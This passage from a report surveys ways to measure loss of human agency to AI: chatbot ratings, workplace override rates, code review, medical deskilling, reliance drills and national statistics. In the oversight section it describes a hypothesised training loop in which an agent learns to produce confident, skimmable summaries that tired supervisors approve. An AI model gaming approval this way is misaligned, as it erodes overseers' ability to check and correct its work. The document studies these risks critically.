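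Users can be wrong about whether AI has empowered them. A false belief feels just like a true one, so the people who gave a thumbs up to a chatbot that confirmed their delusions were presumably sincere. People can also credit AI with something that would have happened anyway. Charmaine, in Singapore, attributed her higher pay to using AI, and she may be right, but nobody can observe what she would have earned without it. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological and social wellbeing. The trials measured wellbeing rather than agency, but they are still a reason to be cautious about users' reports that AI transformed their lives.

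Confidence can also rest on a misunderstanding about the chatbot. Sheilagh, a musician in Beacock and colleagues' study, said, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Marchegiani argues that false beliefs about a chatbot's human qualities weaken the connection between a person's intentions and actions, and so reduce her autonomy. If Sheilagh believed the AI cared about her career, she might have given its encouragement more weight than it deserved. But she only said it felt that way, and the reassurance may have helped her keep working on music she wanted to make.

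An observer can be just as wrong. Suppose an applicant to the invented housing office speaks little of the local language, so she asks a chatbot to write her whole appeal and sends it unchanged. She appears to have delegated an important action, but the letter may be her only way to get the office to consider what she wants. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when Claude calls a partner abusive and tells the user to leave. If the partner is violent, that may be good advice, and the user may have been looking for the courage to act on it.

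Judging other people's values is especially risky. Sharma and colleagues say that people have to discover their own values, and that they don't want to treat all deference as a disorder. Yet their model rates conversations as riskier when a user repeatedly asks for moral advice, although some people think best by asking for someone else's opinion. It could also unfairly rate religious or cultural minorities, because what looks like submission or delusion to an outsider may be ordinary devotion within a community. An AI company that used such ratings to decide when to withhold advice could override people's choices while trying to protect their autonomy.

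It may not be possible to say whether the user or the chatbot made a decision. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month, and researchers then gradually showed them its hidden instructions and the picture it had formed of each user. The study found that the person and the chatbot shared control of the conversations and negotiated it turn by turn. Rating how much control a user has handed over assumes that the user's share can be separated from the chatbot's.

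Despite these difficulties, some judgements are more reliable than others. An outsider can check whether a medical claim is true, and a user's satisfaction doesn't justify leaving a dangerous falsehood uncorrected. The user normally knows better than an outsider what she values, though she may see it more clearly later. Neither a transcript nor an interview can establish whether she could still manage without AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that researchers have to follow users over time to judge whether delegation has become harmful.

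An AI company could test its ratings by asking users for permission to return to their conversations six months later. It would choose some conversations that its model had flagged and others on similar subjects that it hadn't, without telling users which were which. Users would reread their conversations and say whether they still agreed with what they had decided and would send the same messages again. If people with flagged conversations had no more regrets than the others, the ratings would be a poor guide to whether people had acted against their values. Researchers would still have to check factual beliefs separately, because someone who still falsely believes that her neighbours are spying on her would not regret the conversation.

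## Human judgement and oversight in workplaces that use AI

In a workplace, researchers can follow the same people doing the same kind of work for months or years, and many employers already record who decided what. This should make it easier to find out whether people still make the decisions than it is with chatbot transcripts, although the simplest records usually fit more than one explanation.

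Boudreaux's three warning signs are override rates, the time people have to decide, and the scope of the AI's authority. He told RAND that the trend in each matters most.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose a hypothetical large housing office decides 1,000 cases a year, and its officials override the AI system only when they notice that it is wrong.

| Situation | System's errors | Share officials notice | Overrides | Wrong decisions left |
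|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Later, with a better system | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Later, with less attentive officials | 100 | 8% | 8 | 92 |

The override rate falls from 8% to 0.8% in both later situations, but the office makes 2 wrong decisions in one and 92 in the other. An auditor who knew only the override rate couldn't tell the two situations apart. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that officials are exercising good judgement either, since they may reject sound recommendations out of habit or prejudice.

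Records of how long reviews take can help a little in telling whether people are still exercising judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people spend longer on complicated cases, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the housing officials spent four minutes on every file, however complicated the family's situation, they would probably be giving the details little thought. But experience or a clearer screen can also make reviews quicker.

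A change in the AI's authority can distort the override rate. Suppose all 100 errors in the first year were in 400 difficult files, and the office then let the system decide the other 600 on its own. Officials would still make 80 overrides, but out of 400 files instead of 1,000, so the rate would rise from 8% to 20% even though people were deciding fewer files. An office that publishes its override rate should also say which decisions the AI now makes alone.

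### Hotline workers who overruled a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 an algorithm has given them a risk score to consider. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the workers responded when a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

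The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the child welfare workers disagreed with the algorithm's scores about a third of the time. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of the workers' decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went to investigation was 9% under the workers' decisions and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone.

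The two studies are good evidence that the workers used their own judgement and that it made a difference to families, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. Unlike many reviewers, the workers could also draw on what the caller had told them. A housing official who sees only the file that the system has already processed has much less reason to disagree with the system.

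### More code than people can review

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of human review. When a developer submits a change to a program, a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 such changes at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

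The company came close to doubling its output per developer after ten months. By then AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Compared with early 2025, the total number of changes had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed a great deal over the study:

| Share of all changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
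|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Together, these figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

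The problem seems to have been the volume of code, since reviewers did not let AI-written code through more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written changes were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Slower damage is still possible, for instance if the company ends up with code that none of its staff understand.

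Part of the shift was deliberate, because the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. However, its target counted completed changes whether or not anyone had read them. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reader, which would at least let companies know what they had delegated.

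This company was enthusiastic about AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap. For "fleet operators", a group with particularly strong signs of automation, the review rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later dropped below 30%.

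Public records can also make reviewers look less careful than they are. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written changes in popular open-source projects, but notes that people may read a change without commenting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, so people evidently still examine some AI-written code closely. More worryingly, contributors with little responsibility for a project probably know its code least well, yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when they used AI, their changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

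### Anthropic's measure of its own research

Human review matters especially at AI companies, where staff are supposed to supervise the development of the next models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic by June 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This share measures how wide the AI's authority has become, which is the last of Boudreaux's signs.

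Anthropic measured itself and used its own models as raters. Those models might overstate Claude's role or apply the label "leads" differently than a human researcher would. If the company used the same method in both months, the February figure is somewhat reassuring, because raters that applied the label too freely would probably have found more than 1%. But by August there was presumably much more borderline work, such as projects that Claude planned and a person then partly changed, and mistakes about those projects could change the August figure considerably. Outside researchers could check the ratings by rating a sample of projects themselves, without knowing which month each came from.

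An earlier self-assessment shows why outside checks are useful. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the September estimate, which used a different method.

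Even if 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how much control people have over the work Claude leads. Supervisors might stop or redirect half of those projects, or they might approve all of them. Anthropic could make the figure more informative by also publishing how often supervisors stop, redirect or approve these projects.

### Doctors who work without the AI

None of Boudreaux's signs shows whether people could still do the work without AI. Medical researchers have started to measure this in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

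Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others, and the main comparison covers only examinations without it. In these examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

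When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than they had done on their own before it arrived. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would still conclude that it was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason.

The study was observational, and the two periods differed in other ways. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests this extra work could have left doctors more tired or with less time. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience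 would lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits.

The detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the rate should have risen if nothing else had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same.

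In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. The letter's writers think this becomes unsafe only if doctors lose skills they will need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend that doctors practise regularly without the AI, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

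A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

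| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed. At the time of testing, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian result is also uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish drop. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

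AI may even help people learn the skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable concern that researchers should test further, but not an established effect of medical AI.

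The Polish doctors also kept their authority, since they still decided what to remove. Their unaided skill matters for agency mainly because doctors who find fewer growths on their own are less likely to notice one the AI has missed.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents are weakening the skills people need to supervise them. Developers can't test in advance everything an agent might do, so someone, usually the user, has to watch it work. Its plans, actions and permission requests arrive faster than she can properly read them, and she gets tired and starts approving requests without much thought. The agent is also doing the work that used to keep her in practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to take over when a machine fails as it does more of their work.

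Training could then make the problem worse if a company treats approvals as a sign of success. An agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would give supervisors even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

This position paper relies on other people's research rather than new experiments, and some steps in its argument have much better support than others. There is good evidence, including Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, that people often accept wrong answers from AI. The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker. The paper cites research on deskilling, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Most of this evidence concerns people who use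 AI for a task, so we can infer little from it about people who supervise agents for years. The colonoscopy results are also mixed.

The training loop is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Sharma and colleagues found little sign of such an effect when they tested an Anthropic preference model, but they used chatbot replies. The results might differ for an agent that learns from tired supervisors' approvals.

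Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This may underestimate people, since rewards and immediate feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful. But a supervisor who learns of a mistake months later, or never, won't get that kind of feedback, so adaptation seems much less likely in a housing office than in a puzzle experiment.

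Some of their recommendations would be worth trying even if the claim about skill loss is wrong. Staff could record their own view before seeing the AI's, which would also create the records needed to measure staff influence. Organisations could have agents ask for approval only for decisions that need human judgement, and therefore less often, and could ensure that reviewers don't personally benefit from approving the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, so an office with a long queue might soon abandon these measures.

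### Reliance drills

A more direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant wrong recommendations, as the city might do with its housing officials. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call such tests reliance drills in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare them to the fake scam emails companies send to test their employees.

In the invented housing office, the override rate was 0.8% whether the system was better or the officials were less attentive. A drill could distinguish the two cases. If the city planted 50 errors about as hard to spot as the system's own, attentive officials would catch around 40, while inattentive ones would catch around 4.

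Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. To test for it, investigators must therefore plant a mistake that the person could reasonably catch. In their example, a medical student asks an AI model which heart condition matches a certain sound. The investigators have instructed the model to give a false but convincing answer, and the student passes if she reports the mistake. If she couldn't have answered the question herself, failing would show that she lacked knowledge, not that she relied too much on the AI.

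Drills can also do harm. A doctor who misses a planted error might treat a patient wrongly, so investigators have to be ready to step in. Hunter and colleagues would keep drills out of real work where the danger is too great, as in the control of nuclear weapons. Employees may resent being tricked, become too suspicious of good advice, or switch to an AI system that nobody monitors. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting errors, warn that employers could use the results to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

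If an official catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. That range is much too wide to judge one person after one quarter, so the office would do better to combine results from many officials. The drill would also show only how well they catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. Officials who catch every wrong income figure may still fail to notice that the system has left a hostel off its list.

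Fear of liability is harder to detect. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, imagines an expert who overrules an AI, makes a mistake and then has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the AI could seem safer. A housing official who fears being blamed in this way might notice that a recommendation is wrong and sign it anyway. A drill would flag her as over-reliant, and the office might send her on a course about paying attention, which wouldn't address her fear.

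The official might also pass every drill and still sign real recommendations she doubts. If she knows the city plants errors and wants her to report them, rejecting advice feels safe during a drill. It may feel less safe when a real family is waiting and her manager asks why she disagreed with a system that is usually right. The city could ask officials confidentially whether they had signed anything they thought was wrong. It could also follow a sample of real overrides to see whether managers supported the official, how long the dispute took, and who got the flat.

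## Economic, cultural and political statistics

A city can follow a sample of its officials' decisions from the AI system's recommendation until somebody gets the flat, but nobody can do that for a whole country. National statistics cover far more people, and some go back decades, but statisticians designed most of them for other purposes. If the invented housing official signed every recommendation without reading it, she would still have her job and salary, so the employment and wage figures would be the same as when she made the decisions herself.

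A figure is good evidence of disempowerment only if it changes when people lose influence and otherwise stays about the same. None of the figures below does that reliably. Most would be more informative if we also knew whether people could still refuse, redirect or reverse what is done with AI.

### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the part of economic output that workers receive as pay and benefits. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it should fall as AI takes over work.

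The share of output paid to workers in American businesses outside farming has fallen, according to quarterly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026, unit labour costs decline 0.7%* (2026). That is about 0.9 percentage points lower than a year earlier. A broader measure, workers' pay as a share of all domestic income, peaked at about 58% in 1970 and was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

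Most of this decline can't be due to AI. Fortune (2026) puts the average for the decade so far at 55.6%, so the share had already lost most of those points before many firms used AI. A government that promised in 2000 to act if the share fell ten points would have had to do so at the end of 2025, mainly because of older changes. Economists blame cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital, and the growth of very large companies that need few workers. Part of the fall is an accounting effect, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their income in a form that statisticians count as profit.

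Labour's share can also fall without any worker being replaced. Suppose shops produce 80 and pay out 65% of it to workers, while chip makers produce 20 and pay out 30%. Workers get 58 out of 100. If the chip makers double their output and nothing else changes, workers get 64 out of 120, or 53%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Something like this may be happening now, since information-technology companies earn about 30% of S&P 500 profits, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. So AI could be lowering labour's share because companies are buying so much equipment for it, whether or not that equipment replaces anyone.

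The worrying interpretation is that employers need people less, so workers have less bargaining power. Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks the long decline happened mainly because workers lack the leverage to raise their wages, though she doesn't attribute this to AI. What happens when workers refuse something would be better evidence. If a strike over the use of AI still stops production and wins concessions, workers have kept some influence even if their share of income is at a record low. A steady share would not be very reassuring if the strike barely affected the company.

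Politics offers a similar test. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politicians to push back if the share keeps falling sharply, which would limit the decline. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis implies that this pushback should weaken over time. A new law that voters demanded and that raised workers' incomes would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for now.

Quarterly comparisons also have to allow for revisions. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but by June Quartz (2026) was reporting 53.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced the second quarter's figure, 52.8%, as a record low. It presumably revised that figure upwards later, since one quarter afterwards it called 53.0% the lowest ever. These differences of a few tenths of a point are large compared with the fall over a whole year, which is less than one point.

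### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% did, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the bureau. The firms' plans suggested the figure would reach 22% within six months. The actual figure was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, a trade publication citing a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

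Other ways of counting give much higher numbers for around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. In a survey of individuals instead of firms, about 41% say they use generative AI for work (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Some of them may be using a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about.

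The series also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) implies that around 9% of firms used AI in the middle of 2025, so the later figure of 18% would suggest that use doubled in half a year. Part of that increase comes from the new question, and nobody can say exactly how much. Adoption was certainly growing, since by Allen's account it rose by 68% in the year before the change.

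Even a perfect series would count a bakery that asks a chatbot to write its adverts the same as an insurer that lets AI reject claims. A rising number could simply mean that firms have found a useful tool and could drop it tomorrow. To find out whether they could, the bureau might follow firms that are unhappy with their AI systems and ask whether they went back to doing the work themselves. If most of the firms that wanted to go back managed it, widespread use would be much less of a worry. But 21% would already be too many if many firms had tried and found that nobody on the staff could still do the work.

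### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most disputed statistic comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81%, of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, which is the 19% gap reported in headlines.

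Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, with no such pattern where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

All of this fits the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but they say they haven't shown it, and their own checks give good reasons for caution. The next table shows how the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 changes after adjusting for other differences between occupations. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so its first figure differs slightly from 19%.

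| What the comparison accounts for | Change in employment, most exposed against least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. The adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI is good at exactly what people learn at college, but it removes a distortion if the pandemic damaged students' education or demand for graduates fell for some other reason.

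The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to the others before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had reversed by late 2022, whereas the decline went on for more than three years. That is a fair reply to the claim that employment was only returning to normal. From 2022 to 2024, however, the gap was only about 2 points in a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

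Working from home is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the share of new hires who are junior. It makes beginners harder to supervise and train, and it is common in many of the jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, study 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share. In a calculation that includes both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be told apart from zero.

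Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although their jobs are less exposed to AI.

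Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat Lambert and Schindler's method on the payroll data and still found an effect of AI. They also see the decline in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work doesn't explain that decline very well. The two teams use different data and define a junior worker differently, so neither has refuted the other. AI seems likely to account for some of the gap, but how much is still very uncertain.

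Unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

The cause matters a great deal for human agency. If remote work is to blame, employers can bring beginners into the office more often or learn to train them at a distance, which Lambert and Schindler consider a reason for optimism. If AI is to blame, fewer people may get the experience they would need to supervise it or take the work back in 15 years. One way to separate the explanations would be to look at firms that reversed one of the changes and see which started hiring beginners again. Some have called staff back to the office while still using AI, and others have presumably given up an AI tool while staff still work from home. Firms don't make these choices at random, so the comparison wouldn't settle the cause, but it would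 also show whether the drop in hiring can be reversed.

### AI-written text and AI companions

Kulveit and colleagues also worry about culture. A natural measure is how much published text AI has written, but this is hard to estimate because text carries no reliable mark of who wrote it. Some detectors judge each document separately, for example by how predictable its words are to a language model. Other methods estimate only the AI-written share of a whole collection, by looking for words and phrases that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release.

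Even small detector errors can distort estimates of how much text AI writes. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 articles, and that a detector catches 90% of the AI articles but also flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 90 + 45 = 135 articles, a third of which were written by people, so the estimated AI share is 13.5% when the true share is 10%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. They can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on an archive from 2015, where anything it flags is a false positive.

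Researchers cannot use an archive to measure how many AI articles the detector misses, which changes with every new model and with how heavily people edit. If AI's true share rose from 10% to 15% while the detector's catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, it would flag about 13% both times, and the chart would stay flat. People who read a lot of AI text may also pick up its phrases, which would cause the opposite error by making the detector flag more human writing as AI.

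Counts of text would also be more informative if they were weighted by readers. A million automatically written web pages that nobody opens could dominate a count of pages and have almost no influence on anyone.

Even a perfect count of AI-written text would include an applicant who speaks little of the local language and has a chatbot write her housing appeal, which gives her more of a voice than before. It is more worrying when an author lets a model choose the subject and publishes whatever it produces. A researcher could tell these cases apart by asking writers what they had wanted to say before they saw a draft, and what they rejected or changed. Readers also lose influence over culture if they can't find or pay for anything other than such work.

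The use of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues' point about restricted access to usage records applies here, so outsiders depend largely on surveys and on what companies choose to publish. A survey that asks only whether someone has ever tried a companion doesn't distinguish a curious teenager from a widower who talks to one for four hours a day. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of attachment can't substitute for data on companions, because they come from an assistant that people mostly use for other things.

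Heavy use of AI companions could mean that lonely people have found some comfort, or that they are withdrawing from everyone else. Better measures than hours of use would be whether people can stop when they want to, and whether they still have someone to call if the company changes the companion's personality or shuts it down.

### Laws and official decisions

The Census survey covers businesses, so it would miss the housing office and all courts, ministries and parliaments. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, tries to gather figures on AI's role in important functions of society. This is useful, but AI's role can grow without people's influence shrinking, so a count of AI use alone can't show whether people have lost influence.

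Officials, lawyers and lobbyists have always drafted most of legislators' bills. If AI drafted 40% of a parliament's bills next year, we couldn't tell from that figure whether members had lost influence to the AI or gained some from the lobbyists. It would help to know who wrote the instructions, whether members could explain what they had voted for, and how often they changed the draft. Text detectors can't provide this information, and they may misidentify the drafts because legal language is formulaic whoever writes it. Speeches are easier to test for AI phrases, but a member may have at least as much control over a speech written by a chatbot as over one written by a human assistant.

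Administrative decisions are a more promising source of evidence, because people can appeal against them and offices keep records of the appeals. But the appeal figures can be misleading. Suppose the housing office refuses 1,000 applicants a year. In the year before it buys its AI system, 100 of them appeal and 30 win. A few years later, 40 appeal and 12 win. The success rate is still 30%, and the drop in appeals could be mistaken for an improvement.

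Suppose an independent panel decides a sample of the refusals again and estimates how many refusals were wrong in each year. If the estimate falls from 50 to 20, the office has improved, and appeals corrected 60% of its mistakes in both years. If the estimate stays at 50, the share corrected on appeal has fallen from 60% to 24%, perhaps because the AI system writes such confident replies that applicants have given up. The appeal figures are identical in both cases, so the panel's estimates are needed to tell whether people can still get a decision reversed.

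No usable measure of this kind exists for society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues say that the methods are lacking. The main gap is in tracking what happens to people who object to AI in government, more than in tracking how much AI is used there.

### Which figures move early

These statistics would react at different times. Hiring of beginners can fall quickly because firms can leave vacancies unfilled, so it may give an early warning if AI is the cause. Labour's share of income could react much later. If the law required a human signature on every housing decision, the city would go on paying the officials who sign, and their wages would keep labour's share up for years after they had stopped making the decisions.

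Figures about resistance are harder to interpret, because strikes, appeals and complaints become rarer both when people are satisfied and when they no longer expect to achieve anything. Someone who waits for a surge of protest might therefore miss disempowerment, because people may already have given up protesting.

Older data exist for only some measures. Data on labour's share go back to 1947, payroll records go back to 2018, and researchers can run a new detector on old newspapers at any time. But there are few records of how easily people could refuse or reverse a decision in 2019, and it is too late to collect them properly. A city about to buy a housing system could still have a panel reconsider a few hundred of last year's refusals before the contract starts.

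## Why a collection of indicators and not a single benchmark

People, offices and whole societies can gain or lose agency separately, so a measure of one can miss a loss in another. For example, if a city had a panel reconsider last year's housing refusals, it would learn how many of its mistakes were corrected on appeal, but not whether its housing officials could still decide a case without the AI system, or whether workers across the country were losing bargaining power.

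Every measure also misses some of what happens at the level it is meant to cover. An official may catch every error planted in a system's list of hostels and still not notice that the system left one out. Appeal records leave out applicants who have given up. Several indicators with different blind spots can make up for one another, whereas taking the same measurement more carefully doesn't remove its blind spot. Developers can also train their models to raise a single score, whether or not users benefit.

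### What a single benchmark does better

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so a city can compare two suppliers directly. It is also much cheaper than planting errors in a few hundred offices. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks using about 1,050 hours on high-end chips. Anyone can also repeat a benchmark next year, on old models as well as new ones, but they can't recreate the labour market of 2026 to measure it again.

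A single number also makes cherry-picking harder. Suppose each of 20 indicators has an independent 50% chance of improving this year. There is a 99.4% chance that at least five improve, so a company or government that wants to report good news will almost always have several improvements to cite. If it has committed in advance to one benchmark, it has to report any fall in that benchmark.

These are real advantages, but they are worth little if the benchmark measures something other than agency.

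### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Construct validity is how well a test's score reflects what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark for human agency would also have to rely on a contested definition.

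Bean and colleagues advise researchers to measure the parts of a complex concept separately, though they accept that combining several measures can help if none is adequate alone. For disempowerment, separate measures seem the safer default because a fall in officials' skill needs a different remedy from a fall in applicants' ability to appeal.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two standard checks of construct validity from social science. The first is whether models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another that is meant to measure the same thing, and the second is whether rankings agree less between tests meant to measure different things. Desai and colleagues applied versions of both checks to 48 of their benchmarks, after excluding eight whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable.

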